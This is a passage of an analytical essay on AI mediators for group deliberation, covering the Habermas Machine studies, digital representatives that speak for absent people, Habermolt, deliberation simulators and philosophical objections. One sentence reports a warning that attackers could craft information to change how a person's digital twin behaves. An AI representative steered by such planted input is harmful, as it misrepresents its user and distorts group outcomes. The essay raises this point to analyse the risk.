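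The members' opinions moved in the opposite direction from the text. The initially larger side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the smaller side in 20% to 26%. This gap probably understates the pull towards the majority, because if members changed their minds at random, the majority would usually shrink. In a group split four to one, for example, four people can leave the majority and only one can join it.

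The two results may be compatible because a dissenter who finds her objection in the statement can accept the rest of it more easily. A member who opposes lowering the voting age because schools teach too little about politics might support votes at 16 once the statement calls for better teaching first. Whether the group has compromised with her or only persuaded her depends on what it then does about the teaching. People who doubt that agreement should be the goal of deliberation also have a reason here to examine the opinions of those who changed their minds, as well as the statement they endorsed.

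### The virtual citizens' assembly

The experiments described so far recruited people from an online platform and gave each group its own questions. For the virtual citizens' assembly, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects members for real assemblies. It recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online in small groups for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions.

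The earlier results replicated. Members agreed with the group statements about as strongly as before and preferred the revised versions, and group agreement rose significantly. This makes the main findings less likely to depend on the sort of person who does paid tasks online.

Because all the groups had the same questions, the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions.

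| Position | In favour before | In favour after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. The statistical tests used the full rating scale, so a 15-point change on national pride can be weaker evidence than a 12-point change on asylum. Opposition to universal free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was small enough to be due to chance. Opinions on Brexit didn't change, and opinions on the retirement age and the value of the internet showed no clear common shift.

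The most interesting cases for a forecaster are asylum and national pride, where the positions began with less than half of the assembly in favour and finished with more than half. A rule that the starting majority always wins would have been wrong about both, though right about prisons, the minimum wage and net zero. It would be hard to find one simple rule that predicts all nine results, although it might have been safe to predict that views on Brexit wouldn't change. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), an account of a public talk by two of the developers, Tessler said that the shifts were small and that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

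The shifts need more cautious interpretation than the rise in group agreement. Tessler and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and with nine questions, at least one of the weaker results could easily be due to chance. They also report no control group for the assembly, so some of the shift could have come from participants answering the same survey twice, or from having to write down a reason for their opinion for the first time.

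Even if deliberation caused the shifts, it is unclear why the groups moved in the same direction. The better arguments may have won in group after group, as Habermas's theory would predict. A slight bias in the statements of their shared mediator could also have pushed them all the same way, although the study's two tests for bias found no sign of that. The assembly would have been more informative if some groups had worked with human mediators or talked without a mediator.

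It was also an assembly in a limited sense, with three hours of meetings and no experts or briefing. At the talk, Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative". The figures in the table therefore show how people's views changed after about 20 minutes with one another's opinions and a mediator's text. Their views might have changed differently if they had also heard from a prison governor or seen what the asylum system costs.

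### Replications since 2024

No independent repeat of these experiments with human groups had turned up by October 2026. The data and questions are public, so other researchers can redo the analysis, but reanalysis can't show whether a different team would get the same results from new participants. Tessler and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that there has been "relatively little empirical work" on whether such tools are effective. Their experiments covered one country and used a model that was a year old when they ran them.

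*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) includes a version of the machine that replaces people with simulated members. It uses Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and chose among one to 50 candidate statements. The evaluation score reflects how badly a statement fits the simulated member it suits least, so lower is better. The score was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50, and it rose and fell in between without any pattern. There is no election with only one candidate, so by this measure the simulated election didn't improve the statements.

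That seems to contradict Tessler and colleagues' finding that the election was the most important part. But they had trained a reward model on thousands of real rankings and then asked people to judge the statements. The rebuilt version apparently had no such training, and a language model scored the statements. Most likely, the election's value depends on how accurately the votes are predicted.

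Gudiño, Yang and Helbing, in a chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), applied the procedure of drafting, critique and revision to software agents representing members of the Swiss parliament. They built each agent from a lawmaker's votes, speeches and other records between 2003 and 2023. Agents from the same party then deliberated on twelve proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The resulting statements often covered more of the views within the party than its official press releases did, mainly for parties on the left and in the centre. This suggests that the procedure can combine opinions drawn from existing records. The study can't show whether the lawmakers would have endorsed the statements, and press releases usually aren't meant to show a party's disagreements.

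The closest independent experiment with people, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), assigned participants to a dispute with a language model as mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The model was significantly better than the human mediators at reducing negative emotion. It may also have been better at helping people find deals that benefited both sides, but that result was only marginally significant. The model sent more messages suggesting trade-offs, which could explain how it helped and how it might steer participants. Like the 2024 study, this one compared a model with beginners, so it is still unknown how either model would compare with an experienced mediator.

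### Use outside the laboratory

Public bodies have begun to use language models in consultations, but mostly for jobs other than mediation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites Polis, an open-source tool that maps clusters of opinion across large groups, and Talk to the City, which synthesises what people say. Both help organisers see what a crowd thinks without requiring five people to negotiate a text through a mediator. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab has piloted a deliberation platform, DELiberationIO, with the Washington, D.C., government. The platform is meant to help the government understand what residents want, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*.

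The closest British trial took place in the London borough of Camden. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by Demos, the think tank that runs the trial, reports that more than 1,200 residents first said what would matter most to them if they needed adult social care. The organisers then randomly selected 41 of them, to reflect the borough's population, for three online sessions. Afterwards they took the ideas back to the wider public for comment, before a final round with the smaller group.

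Demos describes software that nudged people who hadn't spoken, but no model that drafts group statements. The sessions otherwise ran without a facilitator. Between 83% and 93% of participants said they'd had the chance to share their ideas, but some groups sat in silence at first, and one participant reported that two others "hardly said a word". The Habermas Machine would avoid this problem, because everyone has to write something before the group can go on. It would also remove the conversations in which Demos saw participants bonding, which Demos treats as central to deliberation.

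Recruiting people may be harder in the field than in an experiment that pays them. Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. They hadn't seen any statements, and might have liked a good one, but a council has to recruit people before it can show them a statement. If the sceptics stay at home, the group statement will represent the people who were comfortable with AI writing it.

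## The case for models that speak for absent participants

A council that can't get people to come to a consultation could let a model take part in their place. A carer who works nights can't spend 19 days at a citizens' assembly, and she may not have an hour a week for an online group either. Probably nobody speaks for her now. Supporters of delegation think a model that represented her views reasonably well would be better than nobody, even if it sometimes got them wrong.

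*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the platform of the same name, argues that mediators such as the Habermas Machine have removed only one bottleneck. A model can combine hundreds of opinions quickly, but every participant still has to read, write and come back for the next round. Large societies have long dealt with this shortage of time by electing representatives, who each speak for thousands of people. A model could speak for just one person, who could check and correct what it wrote in her name.

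Organisers could benefit too, because they can't hold the same assembly twice to find out whether a longer briefing would have worked better. They could try both versions on simulated participants, then run the more promising one with real people. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) have this use in mind in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, and explicitly don't propose that models replace human accountability for decisions. Simulation might also help in an emergency. A health ministry with three days to decide on travel restrictions can't convene a panel, but it could simulate the likely objections in an afternoon and ask the affected groups what was missing.

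### When delegation pays off

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, work out mathematically when delegation is worthwhile for two people who have to make a joint decision. Each person has a preferred position $\theta$ on some scale. The AI starts with a guess $\mu$ about what people in general want, and it moves towards the person's own position as that person reveals more. On average, it ends up at

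$$\theta' = \lambda\theta + (1-\lambda)\mu$$

where $\lambda$ rises from 0, if the person reveals nothing, to 1, if the person reveals everything. The decision is the midpoint between the two representatives' positions. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the decision and their own preference, plus the effort of briefing the AI.

Suppose Alice wants a playground to fill 80% of a new park, Bob wants 40%, and the AI's starting guess is 50%. If they meet and split the difference, they get 60%. Each is 20 points from what they wanted, so their squared losses are 400 each and 800 in total. If they instead tell the AI just enough for $\lambda$ to be 0.5, their representatives' positions are 65% and 45%, and the decision is 55%. Alice's loss rises to 625 and Bob's falls to 225, for a total of 850. But if attending the meeting adds 100 to each person's loss and a short briefing adds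 only 20, the total is lower with delegation, at 890 rather than 1,000.

Chen and colleagues find that the same pattern holds in general. Delegation never brings the decision closer to the pair's combined preferences, but it can leave them better off overall if taking part is burdensome enough. They also find that people on opposite sides of the AI's guess reveal more than people on the same side, because each wants to stop the other's representative from pulling the decision away. People on the same side can leave the explaining to each other. These results describe idealised people with one-dimensional preferences, and Chen and colleagues did not test them on real people.

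Bob gains in the example only because his views are closer to the AI's starting guess. If real models behave like this, delegation will favour people whose views a model already predicts, and people with unusual views will have to explain more to get the same influence.

### Equal value instead of equal words

A model may represent someone well without writing the way they do. Jarrett and colleagues build their definition of a digital representative on this idea. They consider any process in which participants act, a mechanism responds, and an outcome results. In their example, the mechanism is the Habermas Machine and the outcome its revised group statement. Every outcome has a payoff for each participant, which here is how much they agree with the statement.

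Jarrett and colleagues propose to test a model that speaks for an absent participant by comparing what the participants get at the end with the model and with the person. A stricter-sounding test would require a clone, a model exactly as likely as the person to write any given text. They consider this test too strict in one way, because a person's spelling or tone may make no difference to the outcome. They also consider it too lax, because it compares texts one step at a time, while small errors can build up over several steps.

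Suppose a draft statement proposes closing the high street to cars. One member writes, "fine but mum cant walk far, who drops her at the chemist". The model representing her writes, "I support the closure, provided that disabled people may still be driven to the shops." The two critiques share almost no words, but the mediator would add an exemption for disabled people in response to either. If the member would rate the revised statement 6 out of 7 in both cases, the model has represented her perfectly. A better mimic might have written "fine, its mad there on saturdays", which sounds just like her. The mediator would then have left out the exemption, and her rating might have dropped to 3.

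In slightly simplified notation, the measure is

$$\text{Representativity}(\pi^*, \tilde{\pi}) = \max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}[Q(\omega)],\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}[Q(\omega)]\Big)$$

$\pi^*$ is how the real participants behave, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is how the group behaves when models replace some or all of them. A mechanism $\tau$ turns either behaviour into outcomes $\omega$, with probabilities given by $f$. $Q$ assigns each outcome a value for every participant, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the two averages. The maximum selects the mechanism and valuation, among those under consideration, that give the largest gap. Despite the measure's name, a lower number is better, and zero means the models are equivalent to the people they replace.

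Jarrett and colleagues prove that clones always pass this test, and that other models pass it if some features of the text, such as its style, never affect anyone's payoff.

What a score of zero means depends on which valuations the researchers include. If they include every possible one, it means the models produce the same outcomes as the people, equally often. If they include only the members' own satisfaction, two rival statements can count as equivalent. For example, the five people who would sign a statement calling for either a trial of votes at 16 or more political education might be equally happy with both. A set of representatives that always led to the trial would then score zero, even if the real group would always have ended up with the call for education. This measure may be good enough for someone who wants to know whether a process leaves people satisfied, but not for someone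 who wants to forecast what they will decide.

### Replacing real critiques with simulated ones

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from the Habermas Machine study. They used 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people, most of whom had discussed three questions. They trained the representatives on 1,332 discussions and kept the other 330 for testing. No person or question appeared in both sets, so the test measured how well the models could represent new people on new questions.

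The models simulated only the critiques. For each one, they received the question, the person's real opinion on it, the draft statement, and the person's opinions and critiques from the other discussions. Jarrett and colleagues also tested demographic details such as age, region, income and past vote, and found them much less useful than the person's earlier texts. Adding the demographics to those texts made almost no difference.

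The representatives were versions of Chinchilla with one billion and 30 billion parameters. Jarrett and colleagues trained them with the clone objective, which makes the real critiques as probable as possible, although they had argued for a different objective. They compared these models with untrained versions of the same size and with the real critiques. PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, judged which of two critiques represented the person better.

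Training and size both helped models reproduce participants' critiques. In a discussion of a wealth tax, one participant's critique repeated their earlier point that a severe tax would drive wealthy people away. The trained 30-billion-parameter model agreed with the draft but objected that the tax should not be severe enough to make people leave. The untrained version questioned whether there should be a tax at all, and the small trained model only praised the draft for capturing the nuances. In the judge's comparisons, the large trained model's critiques came close to the real ones.

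The participant's phrase "as I said earlier" shows why the task was easier than it sounds. The objection was apparently already in the opinion the model had received, so the model only had to recognize that it still applied. The "absent" participants had written an opinion on the question, and full contributions to other discussions, and a model replaced them only for the last step.

Jarrett and colleagues then gave the simulated critiques to the mediator and compared the revised statements with those based on the real critiques. A separate model estimated how much each person whose critique was replaced would agree with each version. Critiques from untrained models clearly lowered estimated agreement, while those from trained models lowered it little or not at all. Both results held whether the simulated critiques replaced one member's critique or everyone's.

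When PaLM 2 judged the statements, the number of replaced critiques mattered more. With one critique replaced, all the representatives did about equally well, and even the small untrained model's result differed from the real-critique benchmark by only 13%. That difference grew to 30% when every critique was replaced, and the large trained model did notably better than the others.

Jarrett and colleagues suspect that replacing one participant made so little difference because the mediator tends to ignore critiques that differ from the rest. If so, a high score may be due as much to the mediator as to the representative. If a mediator ignored everybody, any representative would look perfect, because nothing it wrote could change the outcome. The Habermas Machine does not ignore everybody, since its revised statements gave dissenters more weight than its first drafts did. But a bad representative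 does the most harm to a person with an unusual objection, and an average over all participants could easily hide that harm.

No participant read any of the new statements or rated the critiques written in their name. Jarrett and colleagues call for human validation and for models that also write the opinions. They first presented this work in 2023. Current models would probably imitate people better, but the people being imitated would still need to approve what the models write for them.

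### Agents built from long interviews

A model that speaks for someone who has written nothing on a question has to rely on other information about them. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much information it needs. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games so the researchers could measure how consistent each person was over time.

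In the revised study, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in 2026, received information about one participant at a time and answered as that person. The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers correct | As a share of people's own consistency |
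|---|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Later work often reports such results as they appear in the last column. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), for example, cites a figure of 85% for interview-based agents. This is further from a perfect copy than it sounds, because giving the most common answer to every question, without knowing anything about the person, would score 75%. Interviews close about half of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and interviews combined with survey answers close about two thirds.

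This is still good evidence for delegation and agrees with Jarrett and colleagues' finding that people's own words are more useful than their demographics. It also suggests that a briefing can be short. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The carer might need only one briefing of about half an hour, and a model could then use her answers for many questions.

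Interviews also made the model's answers less generic. Given only demographic details, the model agreed with the person 61% of the time and with a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time. Given the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the uninformed model 64% of the time.

In games about sharing and trust with money at stake, models given interviews predicted people's choices no more accurately than models given demographics, and neither clearly beat guessing the average choice. People who deliberate also have to decide how far to trust and accommodate one another. A model might therefore predict a member's opening position quite well but be wrong about how much she would concede.

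The participants never discussed anything together, so the study provides no direct evidence about where a group would end up. Park and colleagues warn that accurate simulations of individuals do not guarantee an accurate population, and they checked for distortions that other researchers had found in simulated samples. Adding interviews and surveys roughly halved most of these distortions but removed none. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 among agents given only demographics, and 0.38 among agents also given the interviews and surveys. An assembly of such agents would start out more neatly divided into left and right than the people it represented.

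The results of the five experiments are more worrying for forecasting deliberation, because organisers of a deliberation, like experimenters, intervene to see how people respond. The simulated participants reacted too strongly. The typical effect was 8.2 times as large as the real one when the simulations used demographics, and still 4.9 times as large when they used interviews and surveys. The models tended to identify which experiments had larger effects, but five experiments are too few to rely on. A forecaster with this flaw might correctly predict that a briefing would increase support for a policy but greatly exaggerate the increase.

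### Delegation on a public platform

Habermolt lets people delegate to such agents outside a laboratory. A user chats with an agent, which records what it learns about the user's views in a text called its memory. The agent checks the open deliberations at intervals the user chooses and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient. It writes a short opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and may propose one of its own. The platform combines the rankings with the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. Users can also ask their agent to interview them about a particular question before it writes anything.

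By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same content. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the question averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is".

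Low and colleagues suggest that the opinions may reflect the model's own default view of a topic instead of the user's. If so, this is the pull towards a starting guess that Chen and colleagues describe in theory. However, only 33 of the opinions came from interviews on the question, compared with 766 written from memory, and people who agree to an interview may already have more distinctive views. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Together with Park and colleagues' results, this suggests that what an agent knows about a person matters more than how much it knows, so a long conversation about housing may not help with a question about AI safety.

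Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using the agents' opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models judged how well each statement represented every user, given the memory and opinion of that user's agent. Both judges preferred the statements from the platform's own method to those a single model wrote from all the opinions, choosing them in 62% and 93% of their clear verdicts. But the platform's statements were vague, averaging 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them.

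When Low and colleagues asked a single model to be as specific as possible, the scores for usefulness rose to 3.9 and 2.9. They conclude that making a statement more specific makes it less representative, but their judges disagreed about how much. In comparisons with the same baseline, the specific statement won 26% of one judge's clear verdicts and 87% of the other's. Given how much the judges disagreed, the researchers should also have asked the users to rate the statements, but they did not.

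The only comparison with real people came from users who corrected their agents. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion, eight had revised one, although the platform sends a weekly email that highlights an action worth checking. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked at what their agents wrote. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to ask users for their own opinion before showing them the agent's.

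The few corrections show what kinds of mistakes agents make. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and others added considerations that the agent had left out. Another complained that the text was too hard to understand. Overstatements such as "essential" may come partly from the agents' instructions, which require a clear position and forbid hedging. Low and colleagues wanted to avoid bland summaries of both sides, but an agent speaking for someone who is ambivalent would need to be allowed to hedge.

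Corrections also change only what the agent does next. If it has already misrepresented its user in 20 deliberations, she has to find and fix each of the 20 opinions herself. An agent that saves its user more time may therefore leave her with more work if it is wrong. Low and colleagues suggest recording which parts of the agent's memory shaped which opinions, so that one correction could reach all the affected opinions.

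### Trying out a process before running it

An organiser who only wants to test a procedure may not need such faithful agents. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for online polls in which people see arguments from both sides before they vote. Each simulated voter sees a limited number of arguments, votes yes or no, and may then endorse an existing argument or add a new one. The simulator measures coverage, the share of the distinct reasons raised so far that appear in the arguments a voter sees. If people have raised 20 reasons in favour and a voter's list contains 15 of them, coverage on that side is 75%.

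Alssadi and colleagues describe the simulator as based on language models but acknowledge that it doesn't use one to write the arguments. The arguments come from fixed templates, and each voter has a preset opinion that determines their vote regardless of the arguments. Because the voters can't change their minds, the simulator can't forecast the result of a deliberative poll in Fishkin's sense. Alssadi and colleagues also didn't compare the simulated voters with real ones.

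The simulation can still help with design choices. A run with 1,000 voters takes less than a minute on an ordinary computer. In the main set of runs, on whether to guarantee everyone basic housing, food and emergency care, average coverage was 46% when voters saw five arguments per side, 78% with 15 and 84% with 30. Showing more than 15 would therefore give voters much more to read for little extra coverage. Early voters also saw fewer of the reasons that eventually came up. When only 2% of voters contributed their own arguments, the full set of reasons wasn't available until about 800 of the 1,000 had voted.

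The exact numbers depend on invented voters and arguments, and real people might not read all 15. Other results depend less on psychology. Alssadi and colleagues simulated a coordinated quarter of voters who wrote arguments repeating the same two reasons and linked them to popular arguments so that the ranking would promote them. Coverage fell from about 81% to 34%, but only to 46% when the ranking weighted each link by how many voters had created it.

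An organiser could use simulated voters to find this weakness in a ranking rule without exposing a real poll to the attack, even if those voters were quite unlike real ones. Digital representatives would give attackers another target. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* warns that attackers could craft information to change how a person's digital twin behaves, and so change the result for the whole group.

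## The case against letting a model stand in for the group

Better models might fix most of the faults researchers have found in digital representatives, but several philosophers and political theorists object to the role itself. Some of their objections would hold even if a model predicted every member of a group perfectly. Most of these critics wrote about the Habermas Machine, in which real people still write the opinions and rank the statements. Their arguments apply more strongly to Habermolt, where agents do both.

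### Whether agreement is the right goal

Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine's developers misread Habermas as saying that ideal deliberation ends in agreement, when he meant only that participants aim for it. Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which people try to convince one another and are open to being convinced, from strategic action, in which they only want to impose a position. Two doctors who argue honestly about a diagnosis must both aim at agreement, or there would be no point in giving reasons, but their discussion hasn't failed if they still disagree at the end. In a 2022 article that Palomo Hernández quotes, Habermas called consensus "unattainable" and valued political disputes for improving people's beliefs.

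Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but he questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator would produce and what idea of rationality it assumes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also credits him with the point that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discourse, not as its purpose.

If these critics are right, the machine has the wrong goal. Tessler and colleagues describe that goal in their 2024 abstract as "maximizing group approval ratings", and approval can rise without any deliberation. Villagers divided over a wind farm might all approve of a paragraph praising clean energy and the local landscape without having heard a new argument. They would still have to decide whether to build the turbines.

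A misreading of Habermas would not matter much on its own, because the developers could simply rename the machine. Habermas (1998) also gave agreement a larger role than the critics suggest. He held that a norm can claim validity only if it "could meet with the agreement of all those concerned" as participants in a practical discourse. But he was writing about moral norms, and a dispute over speed limits may need only a compromise that people can live with.

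Tessler and colleagues reply in their 2026 paper that common ground doesn't have to mean consensus. They use the term for whatever people accept for the sake of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. A group statement could therefore include both agreements and disagreements. The villagers' statement might record that they all want cheaper electricity but disagree about whether it is worth spoiling the view, and they could later vote on that question alone. People may also accept an outcome they dislike because they think the process was fair, which theorists call meta-consensus.

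This is a good reply, because endorsing a statement is different from agreeing about the issue. Villagers on both sides can endorse an accurate account of their dispute, so a system that maximizes endorsement doesn't have to hide conflict. But the statements in the 2024 study expressed shared values, so we don't know whether members would rank an honest account of their differences above a pleasant compromise. If they prefer the compromise, a reward model trained on their rankings will learn to give it higher scores.

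*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes requiring every candidate statement to include at least one minority critique and a line naming the remaining conflicts of values. This would protect dissent even when including it made a statement less popular, but the proposal has not yet been tested.

### What the design decides in advance

Somebody has to choose what a mediator is meant to achieve, which questions it handles and how it counts votes. Palomo Hernández argues that these choices amount to a view of what deliberation is for. The developers judge their machine by its efficiency, fairness and ability to handle large groups, and he objects that they treat these standards as neutral.

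Palomo Hernández calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, because it looks for the statement that best satisfies the preferences people already have. That description fits the 2022 system, which could choose statements by their average score, better than it fits the Habermas Machine, which counts rankings. But any voting rule takes people's rankings as given, while deliberation is supposed to let them ask what they *ought* to prefer. Suppose a woman opposes a hostel for homeless people in her street. A mediator that predicts her preferences will look for a statement she would accept with her current views. In a discussion, she might have to explain her opposition to someone who once lived in a hostel, and might come to think her opposition unfair. Palomo Hernández concedes that the machine may lead people to reflect in private, but he thinks deliberation requires them to justify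 themselves to others.

Palomo Hernández objects more concretely to the choice of questions. The developers supplied examples, and a language model generated the rest from them. One example was whether horoscopes are good for people to read. Another was whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, a wording that may suggest these taxes have already risen a lot. He contrasts this way of choosing questions with the political scientist Robert Dahl's criterion that the members of a democratic association must control its agenda. He also argues that a model trained on past controversies will miss settled opinions that people may want to reopen. For example, a list of divisive questions compiled from the politics of 1750 would probably have left out votes for women.

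As Palomo Hernández acknowledges, generating questions isn't really part of the machine, and participants could choose their own. Human organisers set agendas too, as they did for America in One Room. So the objection shows that participants need a way to challenge the organisers' choices, not that a model is worse than a human organiser. In a citizens' assembly, a member can say that the question is badly framed. A member of a machine-mediated group can write the same thing in a critique, but the procedure has no step for changing the question.

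People may be less likely to make such challenges because the machine seems neutral. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who wrote the Communications of the ACM post on the machine, worries that people who think a statement is unbiased because an AI wrote it will examine it less critically. He also suggests that people might judge identical statements differently depending on whether they think an AI or a person wrote them. Researchers could easily test this by changing only who the statement is attributed to.

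### Parties, unions and other missing bodies

Another objection is that using a model leaves out the intermediaries who carry on a disagreement after the session ends. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández argued in 2025 that "technosolutionism", the habit of treating political problems as fixable by technology, takes the politics out of disagreement and removes these intermediaries. In his own article, Palomo Hernández says that a small forum needs collective bodies to connect it to the wider public, and that the Habermas Machine leaves them out entirely.

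Tenants facing steep rent increases show what might be lost. A tenants' union can publish figures, back a candidate or organise a rent strike, and can keep doing so for years. If a model consults the same tenants one by one, each writes a short paragraph and receives a statement that also reflects what the landlords wrote. Even if the statement is fair to every opinion in the group, it makes a conflict of interests look like a difference of opinion that better wording could settle, and it leaves the tenants with no more bargaining power than before.

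Habermas had made a similar complaint about technology in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he argued that when elites reduce questions about the good life to technical problems for experts, they remove the public's need to discuss its values and so depoliticise the population.

Palomo Hernández is also suspicious of Google's part in this. He thinks publicising a beneficial use of AI works as marketing and could weaken the demand for regulation. He offers no direct evidence of such an effect, and a tool can work whatever the company's motives. But a public body would still need to decide who should control a mediator, and Tessler and colleagues list who should train and deploy one as an open question.

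Part of the objection is to random selection rather than language models. Palomo Hernández says many of his criticisms apply to other organised forms of deliberation, and citizens' assemblies also bring people in as individuals. Parties and unions could also use a mediator themselves. Tessler and colleagues suggest it could help write a party platform or run a neighbourhood association. A tenants' union that used it to agree on its demands would lose nothing. The objection is much more serious if a city council cites a machine-written statement as a reason not to meet the union.

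### People who never address one another

Sætra asks readers of Communications of the ACM to imagine people isolated in pods, making policy by interacting only with the machine. He argues that this is not deliberation at all. He thinks the friction the machine avoids is useful because disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others value.

People in pods also don't have to answer to one another. Suppose some parents want the school day to start earlier, and one mother writes to the mediator that those parents are only after free childcare. In a meeting, a father who works early shifts could object, and she would have to defend the remark or take it back. A tactful mediator would leave the remark out of the group statement. That would avoid an argument, but she would never have to justify it to him, and he couldn't try to change her mind.

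Tessler and colleagues concede most of this. They accept that private mediation largely lacks the trust and empathy that people build face to face, and that people may need to trust one another later, when they have to carry out what they agreed in principle. But they point out that people may be more honest when nobody else is listening, and that not every group needs closer relations. The parents will meet at the school gate for years, whereas delegates negotiating a document may mainly need an agreed text.

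They also cite evidence that people don't find AI mediation alienating. Participants in the 2024 study usually felt that they affected the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. In a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues, people rated discussions run by an automated moderator about as highly as those run by humans. But those people talked to one another by video, so the result supports using a model as a facilitator but is little evidence for keeping people apart. Tessler and colleagues also suggest a compromise, in which a human facilitator uses the machine to draft statements and edits them before the group discusses them.

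### Fishkin's trilemma

The developers reply more generally that every existing forum involves a trade-off. They base their 2026 paper on Fishkin's trilemma, the difficulty of achieving wide participation, political equality and careful thought at once.

Most voters in a referendum have little reason to study the question carefully, because one vote among millions hardly ever decides the result. An open online forum lets anyone join and exchange reasons, but people with more free time or an organised group behind them can dominate it. A deliberative poll prevents this, but running one for a whole country would be too expensive.

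In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, Landemore calls the tension between deliberation and mass participation a core problem of deliberative democracy. In a passage Palomo Hernández quotes, she accepts that enlarging deliberation means giving up "the ideal of all minds engaged in one common deliberation" for an approximation. Palomo Hernández replies that using the Habermas Machine would lower the standard to a minimum.

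Slow deliberation can also harm people. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys after patients and others complained in the early 2000s that the system might be unfair to some groups. The new formula, which weighs ten variables, won wide praise from doctors and patient groups, but the process took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation.

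The trilemma shows that a mediator can be worth using even if it sacrifices something valuable, but not that the Habermas Machine achieves enough to justify what it sacrifices. We can't call it very inclusive until somebody shows that it works with far more than five people at a time. And if the critics are right that writing and ranking in private isn't deliberation, the machine sacrifices deliberation, as a referendum does, and would be best described as a richer kind of opinion survey. A council could still learn a lot from one, since ordinary surveys show what people want but rarely why.

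### Why a correct forecast is not a decision

Suppose a model has correctly predicted the verdicts of a hundred juries in a row. Few people would accept its next prediction as grounds to convict a defendant, even if they were sure it was right again. Even an accurate prediction can't replace the jury's decision, because a defendant is entitled to a judgment from people who have heard the case and take responsibility for the verdict.

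The same is true of public decisions. Palomo Hernández argues that deliberation can strengthen a government's popular authorisation even when it ends without agreement. If he is right, some of its value comes from people taking part, which a forecast of the result can't replace. Suppose a model had predicted the ten-variable kidney formula in the first week, and its forecast had replaced the deliberation. Nobody could have told the patients who do worse under the new rules that people in their position had argued about the formula and been heard. But other patients may have died because of the 20-year delay. The best use of such a forecast would have been to give the formula to patients and doctors straight away as a draft to criticise.

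Habermas (1998) gives a philosophical reason for the distinction. He criticised Kant's assumption that each of us can judge what is right by imagining ourselves in everyone else's situation. When people's lives and interests differ too much for this to work, each person has to test a norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world. A forecaster that simulates a whole assembly resembles Kant's solitary reasoner, although it has far more information about other people.

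Habermas seems to ask only whether people *could* agree to a norm, and a defender of forecasts could fairly point out that an accurate forecast is evidence about that. But even if the forecast is good evidence that the norm is acceptable, the people concerned still wouldn't have accepted it.

The defender might also say that a group's verdict has authority because good reasons support it, so a forecast with the same reasons deserves the same authority. On that view, the authority comes entirely from the reasons, so the council should publish them and let residents judge them, without adding that the residents would have agreed.

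This argument limits the authority of human samples too. The 523 people who met in Dallas could not decide anything for other Americans, and the Irish assembly could only make recommendations on abortion. A forecast could also serve as advice, as long as officials call it a forecast and don't present it as what the people have said.

### Where a forecast may be enough

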